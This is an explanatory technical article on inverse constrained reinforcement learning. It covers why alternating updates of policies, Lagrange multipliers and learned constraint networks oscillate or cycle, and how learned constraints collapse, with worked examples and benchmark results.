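# Training instability when constraint networks and policies are learned in alternation

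## What is trained when constraints are learned from demonstrations?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, collects a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a list of things the agent must not do. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is used when nobody has written that list. The learner is given the reward and must infer the constraint from recordings of an expert who respects it. This is useful for tasks like driving, where it is easy to reward a quick arrival but hard to spell out everything a careful driver avoids doing on the way.

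Learning constraints from demonstrations grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers an unknown reward from demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry adapted that idea to constraints in small worlds with a finite list of states and known dynamics. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) replaced the list with a neural network, which extended the approach to simulated robots with continuous movements. Most later methods build on theirs.

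### What an expert's behaviour gives away

One of their tasks uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that runs along a line and earns reward for the distance it covers in either direction. Running backward is easier than running forward, so an agent trained only to maximize reward goes backward. The expert never goes past x = −3. The learner has the reward function, so it can infer that the expert is giving up reward, and the natural explanation is that the region beyond x = −3 is forbidden.

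If the expert ran forward from the start, its recordings fit a wall at x = −1 as well as one at x = −3. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that demonstrations cannot distinguish between candidate constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits. Avoided behaviour is evidence of a constraint only if it was available to the expert and would have been rewarding, because the expert had no reason to try unrewarding behaviour even if it was allowed.

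*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the ambiguity with a grid in which an expert takes a detour. Three walls are consistent with the path, but only the middle one explains why the expert took the longer route. A constraint that forbids everything the expert did not do would also fit the demonstrations perfectly, but it would be of little use for anything else. Researchers therefore usually look for the smallest constraint that accounts for the demonstrations.

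### The constrained problem and its multiplier

The formal setting is a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The constrained version adds a cost c(s, a) and a budget α. Write J(π, f) for the total of some quantity f that policy π accumulates over an episode, on average. The agent's problem is then:

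maximize J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ α

A constraint is hard when its budget is zero, meaning the policy may never enter a state with positive cost, and soft when its budget is positive. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) uses the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". As a hard constraint, this rule limits every episode to 3 units, while as a soft constraint it limits only the average across episodes, so some episodes may use 4.

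The standard way to solve such a problem is to fold the constraint into the reward with an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier λ:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: J(π, r) − λ (J(π, c) − α)

For a fixed λ this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. The multiplier then follows its own rule, with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J(π, c) − α))

The multiplier λ rises while the policy's constraint cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. As a hypothetical example, suppose the robot earns 1.0 for a backward step and 0.6 for a forward step, and each step in the forbidden region has a constraint cost of 1. At λ = 0.2, a backward step in that region is worth 0.8, so the policy keeps running backward, exceeds the limit, and drives λ up. At λ = 0.5, the same step is worth only 0.5, so running forward is better.

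Anwar and colleagues aim to learn hard constraints, but their cost comes from a network whose output never reaches exactly zero, so no policy could meet a budget of zero. They therefore prescribe a very small positive budget α in the text, but their table of settings lists it as 0.0 for every task. If that figure is literal rather than rounded, the measured cost always exceeds the budget, and the rule above can only increase λ.

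### The likelihood and its gradient

How should the learner score a candidate constraint? Anwar and colleagues follow Scobee and Sastry and use a maximum-entropy model of the expert. It assigns each trajectory τ (the full sequence of states and actions in an episode) the probability

P(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) · 1[τ is allowed] / Z

where r(τ) is the trajectory's total reward, the indicator 1[…] equals 1 for allowed trajectories and 0 for the rest, and Z sums exp(β r(τ)) over everything allowed. The number β expresses how good an optimizer the expert is: at zero it acts at random, and as β grows it approaches perfection. The formula holds only for deterministic environments, a limit the paper concedes.

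On this account, the best constraint is the one that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. Forbidding a trajectory that the expert took makes their likelihood zero. As in the robot argument, forbidding one that the expert did not take makes the remaining trajectories more probable, because it removes a term from Z, and the gain is greatest when the removed trajectory had a high reward. But the constraint with the highest likelihood is then the one that forbids every trajectory outside the demonstrations, so maximizing likelihood is not enough on its own.

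A continuous world has too many state-action pairs to list, so the constraint network stands in for the indicator. It outputs a score ζ(s, a) between 0 and 1, near 1 for "allowed", and the score of a trajectory, ζ(τ), is the product of the scores of its steps. With N expert trajectories τᵢ and network parameters θ, the average log-likelihood is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [β r(τᵢ) + log ζ(τᵢ)] − log ∫ exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) dτ

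To improve the network one needs the gradient with respect to θ. The reward terms in the sum drop out, because they do not depend on θ. For the integral, the identity ∇ζ = ζ ∇log ζ turns the derivative into an average of ∇log ζ(τ), weighted by exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) / Z. Those weights are the probabilities of the trajectories under the current constraint. So:

∇L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇log ζ(τᵢ) − E[∇log ζ(τ)]

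with the expectation E taken over trajectories of a policy trained against the current constraint. The first term pushes the "allowed" score up wherever the expert went. The second pushes it down wherever the current policy goes. Where the two visit the same places equally often the pushes cancel, and when their averages agree everywhere the network stops changing.

Anwar and colleagues add a regularizer that penalizes scores below 1, so that the network forbids no more than necessary. In the derivation, the second term requires samples from the maximum-entropy distribution. A policy reaches that distribution only if its training rewards randomness with weight 1/β, but the settings list this weight as 0.0 for every task. The samples therefore come from a more ordinary reward-maximizing policy, and the gradient is an approximation.

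### One round of training

Computing the constraint network's gradient requires a policy trained on the current constraint, so the algorithm alternates between training the policy and updating the constraint network. A round on HalfCheetah goes as follows.

1. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy, trains the policy on the reward minus λ times the learned cost. The learned cost is one minus the "allowed" score.
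2. The multiplier moves up or down according to how the policy's learned cost compares with the budget. This happens in alternation with the policy updates. On HalfCheetah λ starts at 1.0 with a step size of 0.1; for Ant, a four-legged robot, the values are 0.1 and 1.0.
3. The policy runs in the simulator and produces a fresh set of trajectories. The simulator contains no trace of the true constraint, so nothing stops the robot at x = −3.
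4. The constraint network takes up to ten gradient steps on the expert's trajectories and the fresh ones, with a correction for samples that go stale (importance sampling) and a rule that ends the updates if the network has moved too far (early stopping).

Suppose the network initially gives all positions similar scores. The robot then runs backward, because that earns more reward. Its trajectories cluster at negative x while the expert's lie elsewhere, so training lowers the network's scores for negative positions. In the next round, running backward incurs a penalty weighted by λ, and the robot eventually turns around. From then on, new trajectories contain few backward steps, and most of the policy data resembles the expert data.

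The datasets are small. Anwar and colleagues used ten expert trajectories of 1,000 steps for HalfCheetah and 45 trajectories of 500 steps for Ant. Their constraint network for HalfCheetah has a single hidden layer of 20 units, while the policy has two layers of 64 units each.

### Three nested problems

Kim and colleagues wrote the whole procedure as a single formula, a game between the learned constraint, the multiplier and the policy. With πE for the expert's policy:

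max over c, max over λ > 0, min over π: J(πE, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

At the innermost level, the cost and multiplier are fixed, and the policy minimizes the difference by collecting as much of r − λc as it can. The next level sets the multiplier, which determines how heavily the cost counts. The outermost level picks the cost function under which the expert does best relative to the best competing policy. The inner minimum can never be above zero, because the competing policy could always copy the expert. The two outer levels push this minimum up toward zero by searching for a cost and a weight under which no policy beats the expert.

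Multiplying out the same expression shows what has happened to the budget:

[J(πE, r) − J(π, r)] + λ [J(π, c) − J(πE, c)]

The second bracket compares the policy's cost with the expert's. Kim and colleagues set the budget to the expert's cost under the current cost function, rather than fixing α in advance, so the policy has to be at least as safe as the expert. The ambiguity described earlier remains. If the reward is itself an allowed cost function, then choosing c = r and λ = 1 makes r − λc zero everywhere, so all policies score the same and the difference is zero.

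Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judge that this game generally matches the 2021 method except for implementation details, including the fixed budget and the likelihood-based update. The three-level description has since become the usual one. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it inherently complex because its variables depend on one another. The loop also remains in use. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes an inner step that trains a constrained policy and an outer step that trains a classifier to tell the policy's states from the expert's.

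Taken literally, the formula requires a fully trained policy before the constraint changes at all. Implementations vary widely in how closely they follow this. When Gaurav and colleagues ran the 2021 method on HalfCheetah, they listed 125 rounds, each with 10,000 simulator steps of policy training, or ten full-length episodes. For their own method they listed five rounds, and the settings work out to about 200,000 steps in each. The totals are similar, but their method gives the policy about twenty times as many steps to adapt to each new constraint.

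### How researchers judge a run

Training produces a policy and a constraint network, and either can be good while the other is bad. The papers use several measures to evaluate them.

The violation rate is the share of episodes in which the policy breaks the true constraint at least once. The feasible reward is the reward collected in an episode before the first violation. Both measures come from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022, usually dated 2023 after its conference publication). Its main text defines feasible reward as above, but some captions describe it as the reward from trajectories without any violation. Hugessen and colleagues explicitly use the main text's definition. The 2021 paper counted violations per time step, which can give a much lower rate. If a robot breaks the constraint once in a 1,000-step episode,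 the per-step rate is 0.1%, but the whole episode counts toward the violation rate. More recent work such as *ILCL* (2025), which learns constraints expressed in temporal logic, also counts by episode.

Constraint error measures the network directly. Gaurav and colleagues compute it by averaging the squared difference between the learned and true constraints over a uniform grid of the relevant inputs. For HalfCheetah, the grid runs from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.1. They also moved the limit from −3 to −1 to make the task harder, so their numbers are not comparable with those from other versions of the task. On that grid, a network that allows everything has an error of about 0.4, and one that forbids everything has an error of about 0.6. Another measure compares how often the policy and the expert visit each cell of the grid.

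None of these metrics is reliable on its own. A policy can have no violations because it hardly moves or falls over immediately. On the benchmark's walking task, the GAIL-constraint baseline (defined below) had a violation rate of 0% and a feasible reward of about 28, while MECL, the benchmark's version of the 2021 method, violated constraints in 19% of episodes and collected about 127, so the two metrics rank the methods differently. A policy that violates constraints in every episode can still have a high feasible reward if the violations happen near the end.

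A good constraint does not guarantee good behaviour either. On HalfCheetah, Gaurav and colleagues reported a constraint error of 0.05 for their method and 0.35 for the 2021 method, but their method had the larger mismatch with the expert's visits, at 10.2 against 7.5. They attributed this to policy training failing to find the best policy for a nearly correct constraint. The mismatch varied so much across runs, with spreads of 7.5 and 5.0 respectively, that the order of the two methods could be due to chance. The constraint errors are further apart, but constraint error is a limited measure because it gives equal weight to every point on the grid, including points that neither the expert nor the policy ever visits.

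### The benchmark's tasks and two of its methods

Before Liu and colleagues introduced their benchmark, each group built its own environments and expert data. The benchmark includes five robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, two highway-driving tasks and some small grids. In the robot tasks, the true constraint is always a limit on the x-coordinate, and the agent can earn more reward by crossing it.

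| Task | Source of reward | Allowed region | Maximum steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Half-Cheetah | Distance moved, less a charge for large actions | x ≥ −3 | 1,000 |
| Blocked Ant | Distance from the origin, plus a bonus for staying balanced | x ≥ −3 | 500 |
| Biased Pendulum | 1 per step left of x = −0.01, falling to 0.1 at x = 0 and beyond | x ≥ −0.015 | 100 |
| Blocked Walker | Distance moved, less a charge for large actions; a fall ends the episode | x ≥ −3 | 500 |
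| Blocked Swimmer | Distance moved, less a charge for large actions | x ≤ 0.5 | 500 |

In the pendulum task, the agent balances a pole on a cart and can earn the full reward only in a strip 0.005 units wide, between the point where the reward reaches its maximum and the point where the constraint begins. An error of 0.01 units in the learned boundary therefore determines the outcome of this task, though it would hardly matter in the tasks with running robots.

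The experts are trained agents. Liu and colleagues trained them using PPO with the true constraint, enforced by a multiplier, then recorded their trajectories and discarded any that violated the constraint. The demonstrations are therefore safe but not necessarily optimal. On some of the easier tasks, the ICRL methods outperformed the expert, so a score above the expert's does not by itself indicate an error.

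Maximum entropy constraint learning (MECL) is the benchmark's implementation of the method of Anwar and colleagues. It trains the constraint network with the likelihood gradient and the policy with PPO and a multiplier.

GAIL-constraint, called GACL in the benchmark, is a baseline that Anwar and colleagues devised. It adapts generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a discriminator network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent learns to behave so that the discriminator can't tell them apart. In the constrained variant, the agent maximizes r(s, a) + log ζ(s, a), where ζ is the discriminator. The added term is zero where ζ is 1 and falls toward minus infinity as ζ approaches 0. Only the policy and the discriminator are trained, because the method has no budget or multiplier.

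A penalty and a constraint that fit the same demonstrations can lead to different behavior when the task changes. This example comes from the survey by Liu and colleagues, with numbers added. A short route through a certain square gives a reward of 10, a detour gives 9, and the expert takes the detour. A learning algorithm can fit this choice by forbidding the square or by attaching a penalty of 1.5 to it. If the reward for the detour then drops to 8, the agent with the constraint still takes the detour, but the agent with the penalty goes through the square because 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, which is more than 8.

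### Seeds

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It fixes the initial weights of the networks, the actions the policy tries, and the order in which training examples arrive. In ICRL, one seed means one complete training run, in which a constraint network and a policy start from scratch and train together. Runs with different seeds use the same task, code and settings. On the benchmark they also use the same expert demonstrations, so differences between them come from the training process, not the data.

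Experiments are usually repeated with five random seeds. Liu and colleagues used seeds 123, 321, 456, 654 and 666 for the robot tasks and three of those for driving. Gaurav and colleagues used seeds 1 to 5, and Anwar and colleagues used ten seeds on their two main robot tasks. The papers also report different error margins. The 2021 paper shades its curves by the standard error, the benchmark gives standard deviations, and Hugessen and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals. With five seeds, the standard error is less than half the standard deviation, so the same results look more than twice as steady when reported with the standard error.

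The benchmark's significance tests compare 100 test episodes from the models of one seed and then average the p-values over the five seeds. A hundred episodes measure one trained policy quite precisely, but they don't show what another seed would have produced.

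## Why do the alternating updates oscillate?

The policy and the Lagrange multiplier adapt to each other gradually, so each is still moving when it reaches the right value, and it overshoots. The updates therefore oscillate even though the multiplier's update rule looks self-correcting. This happens even in a problem with a single decision, no neural network, no sampling noise and a constraint that never changes.

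### One decision, one multiplier

An agent chooses between a safe action, which pays nothing and costs nothing, and a risky action, which pays 1 and costs c. Its policy is a single number p, the probability of taking the risky action. The average cost is then cp, and the budget α is smaller than c. The Lagrangian, meaning the reward minus the weighted excess cost, is

L(p, λ) = p − λ(cp − α)

The policy climbs this function and the multiplier descends it. The slope in p is 1 − λc, so p rises while λ is below 1/c and falls while λ is above it. The slope in λ is −(cp − α), so going downhill means raising λ while the cost cp is above α. Both stand still only where both slopes are zero, at the saddle point:

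p = α/c and λ = 1/c

Here the agent spends exactly its budget, and the penalty λc cancels the reward of 1. Every p therefore gives the same value of L when λ = 1/c, so nothing pulls a wrong p back to α/c. Only a change in λ can correct p, and that change moves λ away from its own correct value.

With c = 1 and α = 0.3, the saddle point is at p = 0.3 and λ = 1. If training starts at p = 0.5 and λ = 1, the policy is over budget, so λ rises. The risky action is then no longer worthwhile, and p starts to fall. But λ keeps rising until p reaches 0.3, when λ is about 1.2. Because λ is then furthest above 1, p is falling fastest as it passes 0.3, and it continues to about 0.1. Meanwhile, λ starts to fall, and it is falling fastest as it passes 1 because p is then furthest from 0.3.

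*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a test problem with these same numbers, stated as a minimum for the safe action instead of a maximum for the risky one. A standard method run on this problem for 1,000 updates oscillated around the solution.

### Spirals and closed loops

Whether the swings grow depends on the order of the updates. Measure both variables from the saddle point, with x = p − α/c and y = λ − 1/c. If they update at the same moment with step size η, each using the other's old value, then

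x ← x − ηc·y
y ← y + ηc·x

Squaring and adding the two lines makes the cross terms cancel:

new (x² + y²) = (1 + η²c²) · old (x² + y²)

The distance from the saddle point therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + η²c²) at every step, however small η is. Each step also turns the point around the saddle by an angle of arctan(ηc), so the path spirals outward. The distance grows because each step follows the tangent of a circle centered on the saddle point, and a tangent leads out of its circle.

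With ηc = 0.1, one full turn takes about 63 steps. The distance grows by 0.5% per step, or 37% per turn, and doubles in about 139 steps. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it. With ηc = 0.01, a turn takes about 628 steps and the distance grows by 3% per turn.

In the alternating version, the policy moves first and the multiplier then uses the new x. This small change has a large effect. Substituting the new values shows that the quantity

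x² + y² − ηc·xy

is the same after every round. Points that share a value of this quantity form an ellipse, so the pair stays on the ellipse where it started. It neither spirals out nor settles. At ηc = 0.1 the ellipse is almost a circle, with its longest radius only 5% longer than its shortest, and a turn again takes about 63 steps.

*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proves both results for a game whose payoff is the product of two numbers. The one-decision problem has the same form, because L equals a constant minus c·xy. The paper aims to explain why generative adversarial networks, which pit a network that produces samples against a discriminator, are hard to train. It points out that the oscillation does not come from random sampling, so larger batches of data would not remove it.

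The results also hold for games with many variables. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) studies the alternating version of such games. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) shows that simultaneous updates diverge for any step size, while alternating updates stay bounded for step sizes up to a limit, which corresponds to ηc = 2 in the example.

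### What the limits on p and λ change

The probability p must stay between 0 and 1, and the multiplier cannot go below zero. With simultaneous steps from the same starting point, p reaches 0 at about step 92. After that, p and the multiplier repeat a cycle in which p falls to 0 and rises back to about 0.65.

With alternating steps, hitting the boundary helps shrink the oscillation. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) followed the updates in rock-paper-scissors. At first the strategies hit the edge of the allowed region, and each contact reduced a measure of distance like the one above. Once the loop was small enough to fit inside the region, it stopped shrinking and repeated.

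For hard constraints, the budget is close to zero, so the saddle point lies right next to p = 0 and only a very small loop fits between them. With c = 1 and α = 0.01, p ends up swinging between 0 and about 0.02. Simple back-and-forth between policy and multiplier therefore doesn't fully explain large swings in a hard-constraint run. They probably also involve overshooting in policy training or a constraint that changes.

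Code that updates the policy and the multiplier in turn can still behave like the simultaneous version. In Liu and colleagues' pseudocode for the benchmark's policy training, the agent collects trajectories, updates the policy, and then updates the multiplier with the costs from those same trajectories. The multiplier update therefore depends on the policy as it was before its own update. In the one-decision problem, this is exactly the simultaneous rule.

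### Why the average can settle when the last policy does not

The multiplier's rule explains why averaging works. Each update adds η(cp − α) to λ. Adding up T updates and dividing by ηcT gives

average p − α/c = (λ_T − λ_0) / (ηcT)

As long as λ stays within some range, the numerator is bounded while the denominator keeps growing, so the average of p approaches α/c. In the example's alternating loop, λ stays within about 0.2 of its starting value. After 1,000 steps with η = 0.1, the average p is therefore within 0.002 of 0.3, but the current p can still be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. By the same argument with p and λ swapped, the average of λ approaches 1/c.

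Averaging fails if the pair spirals outward without limits, because the numerator in the formula then grows exponentially, faster than T. Gidel and colleagues prove that the average diverges in this case. Nan and colleagues show that, with limits in place, the average under alternating steps approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/T if the equilibrium lies inside the allowed region and the step size is small enough. In their experiments on random games, with a fixed step size of 0.01 and a million iterations, the simultaneous version failed to converge.

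Training the policy to completion before each multiplier update does not make the last policy correct. In the example, the best response to any λ below 1 is to take the risky action every time, and the best response to any λ above 1 is never to take it. The multiplier rises by 0.07 after a risky round and falls by 0.03 after a safe one, so it stays close to 1. The policy flips between p = 1 and p = 0 and is risky in 30% of rounds, which is the correct average, but no single policy is near 0.3.

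The standard way to turn the average into a policy is to keep every policy from training and draw one at random for each episode. The constrained learner in Kim and colleagues' algorithm returns such a mixture. Lu and colleagues object that this takes a lot of memory and that the mixture respects the budget only on average over the draw. In the loop above, about half of the stored policies are over budget, and the worst has a cost of 0.5 against a limit of 0.3. The mixture is therefore a poor fit for a robot that should stay out of a forbidden area, because some episodes would use a reckless policy.

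In practice, researchers normally test the final policy, and oscillation can leave that policy in violation of the constraint. This happened to a standard method in the experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), while two modified methods ended within the constraint. One of the modified methods earned slightly less reward because it adds regularization terms that shift the solution.

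Such terms give L some curvature, so that one value of p is best even when λ = 1/c. A common one is the bonus for randomness that Anwar and colleagues left at zero. Researchers are still working on oscillation in constrained reinforcement learning. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to delayed responses and overshooting, and adds a quadratic penalty to create the missing curvature.

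### When the constraint moves too

In ICRL, the constraint also changes during training. This allows another kind of cycle, and averaging does not repair it.

Suppose three routes lead to the same destination, with rewards of 3 for route A, 2 for route B and 1 for route C. The expert takes C because A and B are forbidden. Suppose also that after each round, the constraint network forbids the route the latest policy took, unless the expert also took it, and lifts its earlier prohibitions.

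| Round | Forbidden while the policy trains | Route the policy takes | Forbidden afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A | A |
| 2 | A | B | B |
| 3 | B | A | A |
| 4 | A | B | B |

The policy switches between A and B forever and never reaches C. After two rounds, the learner has enough information to forbid both A and B, which would leave only C, but it never uses both observations at once. Averaged over rounds, the policy takes A half the time and B half the time, while the expert takes neither.

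A constraint network can stop forbidding a route once the policy stops taking it. In round 2 the policy takes B, so the likelihood gradient lowers B's "allowed" score and raises C's. Neither the policy nor the expert takes route A, so no data keep its score low, and the regularizer pushes it back up. A neural network also uses the same weights for all its inputs, so an update meant for B can change A's score.

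Real networks forget more gradually, because each round allows only a few gradient steps. We can model this with a milder version of the example, in which each round adds an amount u to the cost of the forbidden route the policy just took and subtracts an amount d from the cost of a forbidden route it did not take. We assume the multiplier is large enough for a full penalty to outweigh the extra pay. If d equals u, the policy still switches between A and B forever. If d is smaller, both costs build up until C is the best choice.

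But the policy does not stay on C either. Once it takes C, its data match the expert's and the two terms of the gradient cancel. The remaining term, the regularizer, then lowers the costs of A and B until the policy prefers one of them again. In the long run, the policy takes each forbidden route in a fraction d/(u + d) of rounds. If d is one ninth of u, it takes A in 10% of rounds, B in 10% and C in 80%. Stopping training at an arbitrary round therefore gives a one-in-five chance of a policy that takes a forbidden route.

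Gaurav and colleagues found some direct evidence of this kind of cycle. They normally train their constraint network against a weighted mixture of all policies so far. When they used only the latest policy on Gridworld A, a 7 × 7 grid, training was "prone to divergence and cyclic behavior". On one of their cart-and-pole tasks, however, every version converged quickly. So training against the latest policy makes a cycle possible, but some tasks are easy enough that it doesn't occur. The obvious fix is to keep data from earlier policies, so that the network trains on A and B together.

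A moving constraint also disturbs the multiplier. In the one-decision problem with c = 0.5 and α = 0.15, the saddle point is p = 0.3 and λ = 2. If the policy and multiplier have settled there and an update to the constraint network doubles c to 1, the saddle point jumps to p = 0.15 and λ = 1, so the old multiplier is twice as large as it should be. With alternating steps and η = 0.1, p drops to 0 in three steps. It stays there for about 65 more, because λ can fall by only ηα = 0.015 per step. During this period the agent avoids the risky action entirely, though the new constraint allows it 15% of the time. If the constraint network is trained on trajectories collected during this period, it learns from a policy that the outdated multiplier has distorted.

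### An oscillating multiplier on a grid

The clearest example of an oscillating multiplier in this literature is in an appendix where Gaurav and colleagues test an alternative to their own method on Gridworld A. The multiplier oscillates there without any policy updates.

Their constraint step looks for a cost function that makes a fixed mixture of past policies, πmix, as costly as possible, while keeping the expert's cost within a limit β. In the alternative version they enforce the limit with a multiplier, written μ here to keep it apart from the λ in policy training:

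min over μ > 0, max over c: J(πmix, c) − μ (J(πE, c) − β)

The algorithm takes a step up in c, then a step down in μ, and repeats. This has the same structure as the one-decision problem, with the cost function in place of the policy. Suppose the mixture visits a cell m times per episode and the expert visits it e times. The slope for that cell's cost is m − μe. While μ is below m/e, the cell's cost rises, even though the expert uses the cell. Eventually the expert's total cost exceeds β, μ rises, and the cell's cost falls.

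The multiplier did oscillate. Gaurav and colleagues also tracked the share of expert demonstrations that satisfied the learned constraint. The share started high but fell as training continued, which did not happen with their own method. They set the cost limit β to 0.99 on this grid so that a single cell with a cost of 1 would exceed it. But ten cells with a cost of 0.1 each also exceed it, so small errors along the expert's path can add up to a violation.

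Even so, the final constraint was "noisy yet reasonable", and they conclude that the approach is correct in principle. The slope m − μe may explain this result. For a cell that the expert never visits, e is zero, so the cost rises regardless of the value of μ. The oscillation affects only the cells that both the expert and the mixture visit. The forbidden region can therefore be roughly right even while the costs along the expert's path oscillate.

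The evidence is thin. The multiplier plot shows a single seed on one small grid, while the map of the recovered constraint averages five seeds. If the five runs were at different points in their cycles, averaging them would smooth out the errors much as averaging over time does, and the map could look better than the constraint from any one run. The experiment shows that this kind of update can oscillate, but not how often it does or how much harm it causes on the robot tasks. Gaurav and colleagues give the oscillation as their main reason for replacing the multiplier with a penalty method.

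### Starting value and learning rate

Liu and colleagues list the multiplier among the limitations of their benchmark. They write that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to the multiplier's initial value and to the learning rate, and do not guarantee a policy that consistently satisfies the constraint. Even when the learned constraint matches the true one, the policy may therefore fail to match the expert, which they say causes "significant variation in training". They considered constrained policy optimization, which keeps each policy update within the constraint without a multiplier, but judged it too slow to run inside the ICRL loop.

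They offer this as an explanation and report no experiment that varies the two settings, but the one-decision problem supports it. With alternating steps, the starting point determines the size of the loop. If p starts at its correct value and the multiplier starts 0.05 away from its own, p swings by about 0.05 in each direction. If the multiplier starts 0.2 away, p swings by about 0.2. The learning rate determines how long each trip around the loop takes and, with simultaneous steps, how fast the loop grows. A run with a fixed number of updates stops at whatever point on the loop it has reached, so changing either setting changes the policy that the researcher tests.

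We also can't calculate a good starting value for the multiplier in advance, because the correct value in the example is 1/c, and in ICRL the learned cost c depends on a network that has not been trained yet.

Published settings for the multiplier λ differ widely. When Gaurav and colleagues ran the 2021 method on their version of HalfCheetah, they started λ at 0.1 with a step size of 0.01, both a tenth of the values Anwar and colleagues used. They kept these values for all eight of their tasks and acknowledged that the method might need more careful tuning for each one. Their results for the method could therefore reflect a multiplier that was too low for too long, as well as any weakness in how the method learns constraints.

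### What the theory assumes

Oscillation occurs even in a fully linear problem, so it does not require neural networks. But neural networks undermine the guarantees about averages, most of which depend on convexity. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members.

When there are finitely many states and actions, we can describe a policy by how often it visits each state-action pair. The possible visit frequencies form a convex set, and total reward and total cost are both linear in them. Lu and colleagues use this fact to show that the constrained problem has a well-behaved saddle point. But training a neural network policy adjusts the network's weights, and reward is not linear or even concave in those weights.

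Mixing two policies and averaging their weights give different results, even when each policy has a single weight θ. Let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the usual way to turn a number into a probability. Mixing a policy with p = 0.1 and one with p = 0.5 in equal parts gives p = 0.3, while averaging their weights gives p = 0.25. In a network with thousands of weights, the averaged policy can behave like neither original.

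The main guarantee for constraint learning has the same gap. Kim and colleagues assume that the candidate constraints and the policies both form convex, bounded sets. Networks of a fixed size generally don't form a convex set, because representing a blend of two such networks' outputs usually takes a larger network. The guarantee also requires that each constraint update use all policies so far, and that the inner loop solve each constrained problem properly. Under these conditions, at least one constraint in the sequence leads to a policy that earns as much as the expert and is nearly as safe. The proof bounds an average over rounds, so at least one round must meet the bound. That round may not be the last, so the algorithm uses validation data to choose a constraint. Their deep constraint networks matched the expert in experiments, but the theorem does not explain why.

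Gaurav and colleagues prove convergence without assuming convexity. They assume finitely many policies and that only the expert's policy earns the expert's reward. Their procedure keeps every policy it has found, and each round adds a new one until it finds the expert's. But the proof requires exact solutions to two difficult optimization problems in every round. Their practical algorithm replaces one of them with a simpler problem. They acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee, but report that the algorithm still converged in their experiments.

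A stronger kind of guarantee covers the last policy directly. The results that Lu and colleagues compare mostly apply to policies stored as a table of probabilities, or to log-linear policies, which compute probabilities from a fixed list of features. The results for more general policies require additional technical conditions. All of them assume a fixed cost function, whereas ICRL changes it after every round.

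Gidel and colleagues note that when networks with non-convex objectives are trained against each other, there may be no equilibrium, meaning a pair of settings from which neither side can improve.

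## How does a learned constraint collapse?

A constraint network collapses when it forbids almost everything or almost nothing, so its scores no longer separate safe from unsafe behaviour. A network that cycles, by contrast, still forbids something relevant in each round. Collapse is easy to miss because the policy trained alongside the network can still perform well.

### How collapse shows up in the results

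If the constraint network forbids almost nothing, the policy optimizes for reward and its violation rate is high. Feasible reward then includes only what the agent collects before its first violation. On the benchmark's pendulum task, Liu and colleagues found that GAIL-constraint violated the constraint in every episode and had a feasible reward of 0.85, less than the full reward for one step.

If the network forbids almost everything, the effect on the policy depends on whether the agent can end an episode early. Suppose every step has a cost of 1. In an episode of fixed length, all policies receive the same total penalty, so the agent behaves as if nothing were forbidden. If the agent can end the episode early, for example by falling over, each further step adds cost. The best policy is then to end the episode immediately, once the multiplier is large enough.

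| What the network forbids | Violation rate | Feasible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | High | Whatever comes before the first violation |
| Everything equally, fixed episode length | High | Whatever comes before the first violation |
| Everything equally, episodes can end early | Low | Very low |
| Everything except the expert's path | Low | Near the expert's on the same task, low on a new one |

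These patterns are only hints, because a weak policy can produce the same numbers. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, tested IQ-Learn, an imitation method, and ICSDICE, a constraint-learning method. On one Ant task, IQ-Learn averaged 6 violating steps per 1,000 and a return of 65, while ICSDICE averaged 88 violating steps per 1,000 and a return of 1,257. IQ-Learn's few violations and low return look like the effect of an over-restrictive constraint, but IQ-Learn learns no explicit constraint.

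Constraint error is a more direct measure because it is calculated from the network's scores. In the HalfCheetah comparison by Gaurav and colleagues, the 2021 method had an error of 0.35. A network that output 0.5 everywhere would have an error of 0.25, so the learned constraint was less accurate than a constant.

### Small errors multiply over long episodes

The likelihood in the 2021 method scores an episode by multiplying its per-step scores. A 1,000-step episode scores about 0.90 if every step scores 0.9999, about 0.37 if every step scores 0.999, and about 0.00004 if every step scores 0.99. A network can therefore score every step as almost certainly safe and still score the whole episode as forbidden.

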